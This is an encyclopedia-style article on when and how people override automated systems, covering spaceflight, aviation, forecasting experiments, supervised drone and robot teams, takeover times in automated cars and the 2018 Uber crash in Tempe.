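# Human override and intervention in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems

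## What it means to overrule an automated system

An override occurs when a person rejects or replaces an automated system's action or recommendation. It is one kind of intervention, which is anything a person does to change the system's behavior, including small corrections and stops. Pilots and plant operators have overridden machines for decades. Judges who receive risk scores, doctors whose software issues warnings, and programmers who supervise AI agents now also decide whether to override automated systems. Researchers study how often people intervene, why, and whether the result is better than what the machine would have done alone.

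In February 1962 John Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth, in a Mercury capsule that flew largely by itself. Over California the gyroscopes and the automatic system that controlled the capsule's orientation began to malfunction. Resetting the gyroscopes did not help, and the thrusters kept firing to right the capsule, using up fuel that Glenn would need to hold the correct angle on re-entry. He switched the orientation control to manual. When it was time for re-entry, he reset the gyroscopes once more and tried the automatic system again, and it worked. The capsule was still slightly off, so he adjusted it by eye with the manual thrusters.

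NASA had added the manual controls because the astronauts, all test pilots, asked for them. Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule*, which retells Glenn's flight, also describes flights on which the same controls caused problems. Alan Shepard forgot to switch off the manual control when he turned the automatic one back on, and wasted fuel. Scott Carpenter started the re-entry procedure late and left both systems on for ten minutes. He ran out of fuel during re-entry and came down 250 miles from the target.

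### Kinds of override

While flying above California, Glenn took over direct control of a machine that had been operating itself. During re-entry, he left the automatic system running but modified what it did. Many systems only recommend something, such as a price or a diagnosis. A person can modify the recommendation before it takes effect, reject it and do something else, or ignore it. Ignoring a recommendation has the same immediate effect as rejecting it, but a record of ignored recommendations is harder to interpret because the person may have considered the advice and dismissed it or may never have read it.

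In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) arranged such acts by the mental effort they take. For example, a driver whose car is parking itself can pause it until a group of preschool children has passed. If the car is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree, the driver can take the wheel or tell the car to change direction a little earlier on this one occasion. A plant operator may ignore a warning that a pump is about to fail, keeping a spare ready, to test the prediction. Herrmann defines intervention more narrowly than the definition above, including only temporary changes after which the automation resumes. This excludes emergency shutdowns and permanent changes to the settings.

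The best reason a person can have for overriding a system is private information, which is something relevant that the person knows and the system does not. In the tree example, the driver knows that the soil matters, but the car may have no way of registering this. Without private information, the case for overriding a good system is rather weak. Behavioral Scientist gives the example of an algorithm that is right in 75% of cases and a person who is right in 65%. In a single case, the person can hardly tell whether the algorithm is wrong, and if there were a systematic way to tell, engineers could use it to improve the algorithm. This argument doesn't apply to private information, because engineers cannot build in a fact that the system never receives.

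### Who has to act

Automation can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry one out. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered a framework for deciding which of these functions to automate and how far, reasoning that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". How it changes a supervisor's work depends largely on what happens if the supervisor does nothing.

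Some systems act only after a person approves, an arrangement aviation researchers call management by consent. The person must judge every proposal and needs enough information to do so. When requests are frequent and mostly unimportant, people pay less and less attention to them. Hospital researchers in particular call this decline alert fatigue.

Under supervision with a veto, also called management by exception, the system acts unless a person stops it. The supervisor no longer has to attend to every step but has to keep watching and decide when to intervene. An air traffic controller who steps in early will find it hard to justify the interruption because nothing has gone wrong yet, but by stepping in late, the controller takes over a situation that is already getting worse.

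Takeover on request requires the least from the person most of the time. The machine operates itself until it reaches a situation it cannot handle, then alerts a human, who must be ready to control it directly, sometimes within seconds.

In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly favoured management by consent, in which automation needs the pilot's approval to act, and most often gave control as the reason. Their preference moved towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. But a pilot who is too busy to approve each action is also likely to be too busy to catch a wrong one. Of the pilots surveyed, 78.2% reported that automation had surprised them at some time.

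Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper mainly about industrial process plants, explains why monitoring and takeover are so difficult. Designers who think of the operator as unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments to argue that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Manual skill also fades without practice, so an operator who once moved a process smoothly to a new level may now set it oscillating. To take over, the operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. People who controlled plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to learn this, but an operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm does not have that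 time.

Bainbridge argued that people cannot properly check a computer's decisions if the computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough for the job. The operator has no sound standard by which to judge the computer, and can only ask whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The argument is weaker where operators have information the computer did not take into account, because they can check its decisions against that information, but it remains strong where both work from the same data. Bainbridge also observed that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

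### The four outcomes and what they cost

A recommendation can be right or wrong, and a person can accept or override it, so there are four possible outcomes. The failures are accepting a wrong recommendation and overriding a right one. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes real cases of both. When an automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators undermined the potential benefits of automatic controllers by rejecting them.

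In a made-up example, a system issues 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The operator overrides 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. Each error the operator accepts counts as a loss of 10 units, and each mistaken override as a loss of 1. The second column describes the same operator with a better system, which makes only 5 errors.

| | 50 of 1,000 wrong | 5 of 1,000 wrong |
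|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and the operator overrides (justified override) | 40 | 4 |
| Wrong, and the operator accepts | 10 | 1 |
| Right, and the operator overrides (mistaken override) | 95 | 99.5 |
| Right, and the operator accepts | 855 | 895.5 |
| Total cost if nobody ever overrides | 500 | 50 |
| Total cost with this operator | 195 | 109.5 |

With the first system, the operator makes 135 overrides, and 95 of them, or 70%, are mistakes. The overrides still reduce the total cost from 500 to 195, because each of the 40 justified ones saves 10 units and each mistake adds only 1. An auditor who looked only at the overrides might well wrongly advise the operator to leave the machine alone. With the better system, the same habits raise the cost from 50 to about 110, because few errors remain to catch and there are slightly more correct recommendations to override by mistake.

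The general condition is simple. Let p be the share of recommendations that are wrong, h the share of wrong ones that the operator overrides, and f the share of right ones that the operator overrides. Let C be the cost of an accepted error and c the cost of a mistaken override. Overriding lowers the total cost when

p × h × C > (1 − p) × f × c

This operator improves results only if p, the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong, is above about 1.2%, or between 12 and 13 in 1,000. At lower error rates, the operator's interventions do more harm than good.

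The override rate therefore does not show whether overriding helps. Someone who overrode 135 of the first system's recommendations at random would have the same rate as the operator in the table, but would raise the cost from 500 to about 561. The share of correct overrides does not show it either, because someone who overrides a single recommendation and happens to be right has a perfect record but lowers the cost only from 500 to 490.

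The rarity of the event matters in the same way for alarms. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* points out that because car collisions are uncommon, even a sensitive detector with a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false warnings.

The example in the table is simpler than real cases. It assumes that checking a recommendation takes no time and that a justified override always produces the right decision, although a person may replace a wrong recommendation with another wrong decision. It also assumes that someone can tell afterwards which recommendations were wrong. This is often impossible because the outcome can be observed only after one of the possible decisions, a problem researchers call selective labels.

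### Relying too much and too little

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley proposed a vocabulary for these failures that Lee and See later adopted. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor badly or biases their decisions. Disuse is neglect of the automation, commonly caused by false alarms. These often occur because whoever set the alarm's sensitivity did not consider how rare the event is. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the people who have to work with the result. It can promote both misuse and disuse, so an apparent operator error may stem from how designers or managers divided the work.

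Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it, and it is a form of misuse. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define it similarly for current AI systems and warn that it erodes a user's ability to control them. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, measured the tendency in 80 students performing simulated flight tasks. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always accurate. On six occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. Nearly a quarter followed it all six times. On six other occasions the aid failed to announce an event, and students with the aid missed 2.44 of these events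 on average, compared with 0.18 for students without one.

The aid still helped. It was right about 94% of the time, and students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a similar result from medicine: AI help raised accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4% among 40 clinicians who examined knee scans. The researchers attributed almost half of the clinicians' remaining mistakes to automation bias.

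The cause of the bias is less clear. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses one account that treats it as a mental shortcut and another that treats it as excessive trust. The second account fits Skitka's students poorly, because they followed the aid's wrong instructions even though they estimated that it was correct about 82% of the time, well below the true figure.

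Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even when it outperforms people. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) demonstrated this in five studies with more than 2,300 participants. In the first, people predicted from application files how well business students had done on their course. Some first worked through 15 practice cases in which they saw a statistical model's performance, their own, or both. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for the next ten cases. The model's forecasts correlated with the actual results at 0.53 and the participants' at 0.16, yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 741 participants saw both the model and a human perform. Of these, 83% saw the model outperform the human, but as a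 group the 741 were among the least likely to choose the model. Seeing a human make larger mistakes did not put people off the human in the same way.

The finding held in two different forecasting tasks, but among participants who had seen the model win, the effect was not statistically significant in one of the four studies that allowed the comparison. Participants made a single choice before forecasting began, and it covered either one forecast or a whole series. The experiments therefore measure refusal to use a method, which is not quite the same as overriding it case by case.

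*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and pointed to everyday reliance on services such as Google Search and Netflix. The two results can be reconciled, because in the 2015 experiments, too, most people who knew nothing about the model's performance chose the model, and the aversion appeared only when people had seen its errors.

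People are more willing to accept an imperfect algorithm when they can override it, even slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) told 288 participants that a model's predictions of pupils' test results were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did. A second study, with 816 participants, found that the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. The model was chosen by 71% of those who could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 68% of those who could adjust them by up to 2, and 47% of those who could not change them.

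Participants who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts on average than those who could not, because more of them used it. According to Behavioral Scientist, people who adjusted the model did worse than the model alone, but better than people who relied only on their own judgement. A limited right to override can therefore reduce adherence (the share of recommendations that people carry out unchanged) and still bring final decisions closer to what the model proposed.

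## Operators directing teams of drones and ground robots

A person who supervises several drones or robots is under more pressure than participants in the forecasting experiments, who dealt with one prediction method and one kind of number. The machines keep moving while the person decides, and attending to one means neglecting the others. Engineers have therefore shifted the operator's work from steering to directing. The operator clicks on a map or chooses a task, and software works out the routes. Overriding the software then usually means changing the plan, such as by sending a drone to a different area. Operators can also take over the controls, but they then have to concentrate on a single machine.

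### A simulated search with four vehicles

In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues (2011) tested whether operators improve on an automated planner. Their system, OPS-USERS, directs unmanned aircraft and boats that look for moving targets, track the ones they find and fire on hostile ones. The operator decides which tasks the plan should include, labels each new target as friendly, hostile or unknown, and must approve every weapon launch. The software assigns each task to a vehicle and schedules it.

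The vehicles divide the tasks among themselves by auction. Each vehicle's own planning computer works out how much a task would add to the score of its current plan and bids that amount. Neighbouring vehicles then compare bids, and the task goes to the highest bidder. These two steps repeat until no two vehicles claim the same task. Suppose a boat is about to pass close to a target, while a drone would have to turn back for it. If the target adds 8 points to the boat's plan and only 3 to the drone's, the boat gets it. With four vehicles and ten tasks, the auction takes less than a second. It needs no central computer, so the vehicles can continue their plans if they lose contact with the operator.

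A vehicle with time to spare before its next task can search for new targets. The software divides the map into cells and estimates the probability that each contains a target nobody has found yet. When a sensor covers a fraction f of a cell, the probability p for that cell falls to

p × (1 − f)

If p is 0.2 and the sensor covers three quarters of the cell, the new value is 0.05. Between observations, the software also moves some probability into neighbouring cells, because the targets may have moved. The vehicle then chooses the path with the best chance of finding a target. The number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length, so the software plans only four waypoints ahead. A vehicle may therefore keep sweeping the cells around it while a large unsearched area lies further away.

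Because the vehicles can plan only a limited distance ahead, they may neglect a distant area that needs searching. An operator looking at the whole map can notice this and create a search task there, which the vehicles must fit into their plans. The operator's advantage comes from this planning limit, and faster computers or better search methods might reduce it. The software holds the same map, so the operator has little information that it lacks, apart from changes in priority that arrive by chat message.

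OPS-USERS also requires the operator's approval before it acts. When the planner predicts that a new schedule would perform at least 10% better than the current one, a button turns green and flashes. Pressing it opens a screen with three shapes side by side, one each for the current schedule, the planner's proposal and a working copy that the operator can modify. In each shape, the coloured part of a grid shows the area the vehicles would search, and the rungs of a ladder show the share of high-, medium- and low-priority tasks the schedule includes. A shape with more colour represents a better schedule.

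The working copy starts out identical to the proposal. The operator can drag a missing task into it, and the planner tries to fit the task in. If there is not enough time or fuel, or if more important tasks take precedence, the planner removes the task again. Otherwise the shape changes to show how including the task would worsen other parts of the schedule. The operator then accepts the proposal, accepts the working copy or keeps the current schedule. Operators can therefore examine the consequences of an override before committing to it. However, the planner calculates those consequences with a fixed scoring rule, which Cummings and colleagues point out may not reflect everything that matters in a changing situation.

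In the experiment, 31 people trained for about half an hour, then each completed three ten-minute missions with two unarmed drones, an armed drone and an unmanned boat. The planner could produce a new schedule about every 10 seconds, but the experimenters delayed its proposals so that participants received a prompt every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the mission.

Only nine participants followed the instructions and evaluated the planner's schedules when prompted. They changed about 30% of the schedules. Cummings and colleagues compared these nine with an "obedient" operator, played by one person in 27 missions. This person accepted every proposal, usually within half a second, and never created a search task.

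The nine found up to 50% more targets than the obedient operator, and their advantage exceeded 20% at every prompting interval. They also covered up to 30% more ground when prompts came every 30 or 45 seconds, but not when they came every 120 seconds. This is probably because the vehicles search when they have no other task. Longer gaps between schedules delayed new tracking and attack tasks, leaving the vehicles more time to search without help. The nine still found more targets at the longest interval, which suggests they were better at judging where to look and when to return to an area.

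The operators' involvement made no measurable difference to tracking. The vehicles kept track of known targets between 79% and 99% of the time, and good tracking requires rapid calculations that a person cannot make. The number of hostile targets destroyed was also practically the same. Once the operator had labelled a target as hostile, an armed drone followed it until it received the order to fire.

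The 50% figure covers only nine of the 31 participants. Some of the other 22 essentially ignored the planner's prompts, and others responded only some of the time. As a group, the 22 performed significantly worse than the nine, who played more video games than average and had no military experience. Participants with military experience tended to have negative attitudes towards unmanned vehicles. Cummings and colleagues did not compare the 22 with the obedient operator, so the average participant may have improved on the planner by much less than 50%, or may have made the results worse. In earlier research, they found that operators who refuse to work with the automation can lower its performance and increase their own workload.

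It is also unclear how much cooperation with the planner contributed to the better results, since people who found the task easy may have had more time to respond to prompts. The obedient operator neither changed schedules nor created search tasks, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two actions. The experiment gives good evidence that capable, cooperative operators can improve a search, but much weaker evidence of what an employer could expect from a newly trained operator.

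### Search and rescue trials with real robots

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, made a similar comparison outdoors with real machines. They modelled their trials on the Subterranean Challenge, a competition organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the competition, robots searched tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces for objects such as ropes, backpacks and mannequins representing survivors. A team scored a point for each object it correctly identified and located to within 5 metres. Teams could submit only a limited number of reports, which discouraged guessing. A team led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tied for the highest score in the 2021 final and came second on the tie-break.

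CSIRO's operators could drive a robot by hand, give it waypoints or leave it to explore. In another mode, directed autonomy, the robots chose most of their own actions, but the operator could assign a task or mark a region for them to explore first. As in OPS-USERS, the robots bid for tasks. Nearly all the robots were ground vehicles, and drones flew only in some of the earlier cave runs. The results may not apply to aircraft, since a ground robot in trouble can often stop and wait for help.

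The researchers first analysed four one-hour runs in caves in Queensland. The teams found 16 of 44 objects, four in each run. Across the four hours, the operators drove robots by hand for less than nine minutes, mostly to send them to new areas, which led to two more detections. The operators intervened so little that the researchers wondered whether the robots could manage without them.

To find out, they held twelve 30-minute runs over three days, with a new course layout each day and 16 hidden objects per run. The two operators each had experience of about 100 earlier runs. On each course, each operator first directed a team of three or four robots and then watched the robots explore the same course by themselves. The table gives the number of objects found in each run.

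| | With an operator | Robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first operator | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second operator | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first operator | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second operator | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first operator | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second operator | 16 | 16 |
| Total, out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the robots' total as 81, but their run-by-run results add up to 79. The difference matches two objects on course 2 that came in after the 30 minutes ended.

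Most of the operators' advantage came from one pair of runs, in which the robots alone found 7 objects and the team with an operator found 14. The organisers had added an obstacle that left only a narrow gap. A robot working alone got through but then did not generate a new task, so it never explored the area beyond. The operator thought that driving it a little further or setting a couple of waypoints would have been enough. The scores were equal in three of the other five pairs. On these courses, the operators mainly protected the team against occasional serious failures. Six pairs of runs with two operators are too few to show how often such failures occur.

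A person still had to confirm each detection by the robots in the second column before it counted, because their object detectors produced many false alarms. Unlike an operator directing the robots, the operator in these runs could not correct a wrong label or location. Safety observers followed the robots in every run and could stop them in an emergency.

When operators were in charge, the robots spent 70% of the mission time in directed autonomy and 12% exploring without direction. Operators drove by hand for an average of 2 minutes and 3 seconds per run, and never for more than 3 minutes and 5 seconds. The robots travelled 9,455 metres in total and covered 17,714 square metres with operators, compared with 8,324 metres and 15,937 square metres alone.

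The runs with an operator had two safety incidents. One robot fell into a ditch, and an observer stopped another as it tried to climb a steep ramp. The runs without an operator had three. A robot caught on some equipment, one fell over and one pulled at temporary fencing. The difference is too small to show that operators made the robots safer. Robinson and colleagues also cite earlier research in which operators contributed to more than half of robot failures.

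Directing the robots slowed the operators' other job, reviewing detections. When operators were directing the robots, they took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new detection and another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it for scoring. When they only watched the robots, these times fell to 1 minute 8 seconds and 31 seconds. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because the autonomous run always came second and used the same course and objects. The operators also rated their mental effort and time pressure as significantly higher when they were directing the robots. In a real rescue, a delay of a minute or two in recognising a survivor could matter more than exploring more ground.

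In interviews after the runs, the operators often said they had intervened to save time. Robots left to themselves might explore every nearby corner before reaching a promising area. They also took time to plan, and an operator could drive them faster with a controller. Operators helped robots through narrow gaps and sent a second robot after one that had gone into a tunnel alone, in case the first broke down. They also kept robots away from terrain they knew was dangerous. One explained that the sensors on the four-legged robots did not show enough detail to reveal gaps between rocks where a foot could get stuck, so the operator knew of a danger that the robots could not detect.

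Other interventions had more to do with the operator's state of mind. One operator was in a worse mood than the day before because of technical trouble and felt a stronger urge to intervene. The operator was not sure whether the mood or a harder course was the cause. An operator also mentioned "panic" when explaining a switch to manual control.

After watching the robots work alone, the operators concluded that they had been intervening too much. One now thought it best to "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene". The same operator recalled a cave run in which operators who lacked confidence in the robots took over, rolled them and damaged the hardware. The operators had sometimes expected the robots to run out of time, but the robots reached the remaining areas before the end.

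The scores only partly support this conclusion. Some of the strongest praise followed runs in which the robots had matched the operator's result. After the run in which the robots found only seven objects, the operator said that the narrow passages seemed to require human input. A sensible policy might be for the operator to let the robots explore and intervene when one stops making progress. The operator would have to notice that a robot is stuck, and one operator complained that the only way to detect a motor fault was to check whether the robot had moved.

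### Drone crews in the field

Firefighters have different reasons for wanting a person in charge of a drone. Li, Katsiuba and colleagues (*Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones*, 2024) introduced two drones into exercises with 67 firefighters at two Swiss volunteer fire departments in autumn 2022. One exercise simulated a building fire and the other a forest fire. The drones surveyed the scene, searched for victims and gave instructions to bystanders over a loudspeaker. An officer next to the commander watched the video and passed on what seemed important.

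Participants said the drones could reach the scene 5 to 10 minutes before the crews, which gave commanders time to assign tasks on the way. But many preferred drones that would suggest options, such as the best location for an operation, and leave the choice to a person. One firefighter worried that crews might not search an area again themselves if a drone had found nobody there. A commander compared drones to other equipment and would not use one on a real mission without practising with it about ten times.

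*Navigating Partial Automation in Firefighting with Drones* (Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues, 2025) reports that firefighters in Thailand often preferred to get updates from a dedicated drone pilot than directly from an autonomous drone. A coordinator explained that the drones' alerts were sometimes ambiguous, so the team asked a pilot to check them before acting. Firefighters in field trials also found that spoken messages from drones added to an already overwhelming amount of information. A pilot can filter this information and explain what it means. The pilot, who has more time than the crew to examine each alert, then decides whether to accept or reject it. But this adds a person to the team, which reduces the savings expected from automation.

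Both studies mainly report what firefighters said they wanted. The Swiss drones only appeared autonomous; hidden pilots controlled them to keep participants safe. The exercises could therefore show how crews felt about autonomous drones, but not whether they would correctly override one that made a mistake.

Delivery drones let researchers observe pilots during routine work. *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025) describes 19 medical-delivery test flights in New York State in 2025. The pilot could see the aircraft on 16 of them. The other three went beyond the pilot's sight and relied more on automation. Two pilots, aged 41 and 43, flew all 19.

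On the three long flights, the aircraft deviated less from its planned direction, and observers gave the pilots the highest rating for awareness of the situation. But these flights followed straight lines, while the others followed large loops in stronger wind, so the difference may have had little to do with automation. The researchers call the results preliminary. Their data included distance, speed, battery use and observers' ratings, which measure how well the flights went but not when or why a pilot would override the aircraft.

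### Noticing a drone's mistake

A supervisor can veto an action only after noticing that something is wrong. Designers often have the system explain its actions to help with this, but explanations take time to read. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) examined this problem in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, using recordings of simulated searches by four drones. A drone might fly lower and more slowly because its software had detected mist, or start following something it had classified, sometimes wrongly, as a person. Seventy-eight crowd workers each watched one recording of about 90 seconds, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. The viewers could not intervene, so the study measured whether they understood what was happening.

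In two of the recordings, two drones changed their behaviour at about the same time and one of them had made a mistake. With brief explanations, 64% of the crowd workers understood both events, compared with 48% with detailed explanations, which included the reasoning and changes to the flight. Each recording had only about 16 crowd workers on average, so this gap amounts to a few people. Their comments are consistent with this result, though, and the most common complaint was that things happened too fast.

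The explanations did not protect viewers from automation bias. Five of the seven experienced viewers accepted a drone's report that it had found a person when it was following an object. When only one drone reported something, more than 80% of the crowd workers checked its on-screen video or said they wanted to, but when two drones did so at once, only about 20% reported looking at both videos. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend short explanations that prioritize uncertain and important decisions and make the evidence easy to check. Viewers noticed a direct request for help more easily. When a blinking icon requested manual control of a drone with a mechanical failure, six of the seven experienced viewers noticed the failure and said they would have taken over.

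A flight simulator study shows what can happen without such a request. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues asked 28 people to identify ships from an aircraft flown by an automated pilot, whose route they could override at any time. In one version, the automated pilot followed a fixed search pattern, and participants had to steer the aircraft around areas that enemy ships could fire into. A few had strong preferences about the route and overrode the pattern continuously.

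In the other version, the automated pilot avoided the dangerous areas itself. It repeatedly calculated the control command closest to the one its route called for that would still keep the aircraft out of danger. This reduced the damage overall, but when many ships were close together, sometimes no command satisfied every condition. The aircraft then flew on into danger without warning and took damage unless the participant changed its route. The system was therefore most likely to need an override when the participant had the most ships to deal with.

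Software can also recommend a response. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues tested such an assistant at NASA. Ten certified drone pilots each supervised four simulated drones mapping a wildfire. The assistant displayed a risk score and, when the risk rose, suggested actions such as sending a drone back to base. The pilots could accept a suggestion, change it or choose something else. Some results suggested that they preferred having the assistant, but it made no significant difference to their performance, workload, situational awareness or trust. With only ten pilots, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

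### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Robinson and colleagues cite research suggesting that during complex tasks an operator can often control only one robot directly, but can manage four to eight that are partly autonomous. The nine operators in the OPS-USERS experiment were busy 44% of the time with four vehicles. According to earlier studies, performance can drop significantly when operators are busy more than 70% of the time. If each vehicle accounted for an equal share of the 44%, or 11%, an operator would reach 70% with a little over six vehicles. But much of the work consisted of identifying targets, answering messages and reviewing schedules, which does not increase in proportion to the number of vehicles. The 44% also excludes time spent monitoring the screen, and it comes from the best operators in the experiment.

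One of CSIRO's operators considered four robots the limit for a half-hour run unless the course became much larger. More robots could get in each other's way, and nobody could manage four, five or six of them in detail. Taking over a single robot by hand took all of an operator's attention. If two robots needed manual control at once, the operator had to choose between them.

How often such conflicts arise depends on the number of vehicles and their reliability. In a made-up example, each vehicle needs help 5% of the time, independently of the others. Two or more vehicles then need help at once 1.4% of the time in a team of four, 5.7% in a team of eight, and about 19% in a team of sixteen. Doubling a small team can therefore roughly quadruple the time during which one person cannot help every vehicle that needs it.

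Real problems are often correlated, because bad weather or a lost radio link can affect every vehicle at once. In one of NASA's scenarios, visibility deteriorated for all four drones, but the pilots rated their workload as low, about the same as when a single drone had a battery problem. They could select all four drones and order them to land with one command, rather than intervening separately for each.

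## Drivers and remote staff who take over from automated cars

Unlike the ground robots, a car in trouble often cannot simply stop. At 45 mph it covers 66 feet a second, and stopping in a traffic lane can itself cause a crash. People who supervise automated cars therefore often have only seconds to act, and what they can do depends on their role.

A car with driver assistance steers and keeps its distance from the traffic ahead, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and can override the system by steering, braking or accelerating. SAE International, an engineering society, calls this Level 2 on its scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Level 3, the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over.

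A test driver is an employee who supervises unfinished software that the company hopes will eventually drive alone. Like a Level 2 driver, a test driver can override a car that otherwise drives itself. But the company expects its software to make mistakes, chooses the routes and can check on the driver through a camera.

Remote staff work in an office and help cars that have nobody at the wheel, mostly by giving advice. When the software cannot resolve a situation, such as a blocked lane, the car sends a request, and a staff member answers a question or suggests a path. Companies do not rely on remote staff to prevent a collision that is a second or two away.

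### The steps of a takeover

To take over, a driver has to notice that something is wrong, understand the situation, decide what to do and then do it. An alarm mainly helps with noticing, so a driver who has been reading still has to find out where the other cars are.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, reviewed earlier experiments, mostly with urgent requests, in which drivers took an average of about 3 seconds to respond. They then asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been monitoring the car and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 to almost 26 seconds, so a designer who allows only enough time for the average driver would leave many people too little. At 45 mph, a car travels almost 200 feet in 3 seconds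 and about 400 feet in 6.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, examined how well drivers decide. They asked 315 people in China to rate what they would gain or lose by following or rejecting an automated car's suggestions about choosing a route, overtaking and avoiding a collision. If the car's suggestions are right with probability p, the expected value of a decision is

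p × (value if the suggestion is right) + (1 − p) × (value if it is wrong)

In a made-up example, a car suggests overtaking. The driver values a successful overtake at +2, a bad one at −10 and staying in lane at 0. Following the suggestion is worth 0.8 on average if the car is right 90% of the time, but −0.4 if it is right 80% of the time. The driver should follow it only if the car is right more than about 83% of the time.

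In two simulator studies with 54 participants each, people with more than 3.5 seconds to decide came close to the best choice by this measure. With less time, they tended to use a simple, cautious rule, such as always avoiding a collision whatever the car suggested. Such a rule may be sensible on a real road. The measure compares decisions with people's stated preferences, so a poor score does not necessarily mean that a driver acted dangerously.

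### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an automated Volvo SUV that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Streetsblog (2019) identified the pedestrian as Elaine Herzberg and the test driver as Rafaela Vasquez. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. It draws on the car's sensor data and cameras.

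Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. Vasquez was alone in the car, which had been driving itself for about 19 minutes.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg. The software labels her a vehicle outside the car's path. The car is travelling at 44 mph |
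| 5.2 | The software labels her an unknown object and predicts that she will stay still |
| 4.2 | The label changes back to vehicle, still predicted to stay still |
| 3.9 | The software predicts that the "vehicle" will continue along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The label switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The label changes to bicycle, predicted to stay still and then, 0.1 seconds later, to continue along the next lane |
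| 1.5 | The label changes to unknown object, partly in the car's lane. The software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | The label changes to bicycle, fully in the car's path. Steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second pause in braking begins |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The pause ends. An alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel. The car is travelling at 39 mph |

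Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's earlier positions. Because Herzberg's label kept changing, the software could not calculate that she was moving steadily across the road. It predicted that unknown objects would stay where they were and that vehicles and bicycles would generally follow their lanes. It never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only after keeping that label on the person long enough to measure the movement.

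Uber had also limited how hard the software could brake. If avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s², or one that built up faster than 5 m/s³, the software suppressed braking for one second. Uber added this pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the pause began. If a collision was still avoidable after the pause, the car would brake as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it would only sound an alert and slow down gradually, without braking hard to make the impact less severe.

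Removing the pause alone would have made little difference in Tempe. Braking that increases at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. In that time the car could have lost about 8 mph, and it was already losing about 4 mph by slowing for a planned turn. The more serious failure was that the software had already tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds without predicting that she would walk in front of the car.

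Earlier in the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. The alert before the crash came 0.2 seconds before impact.

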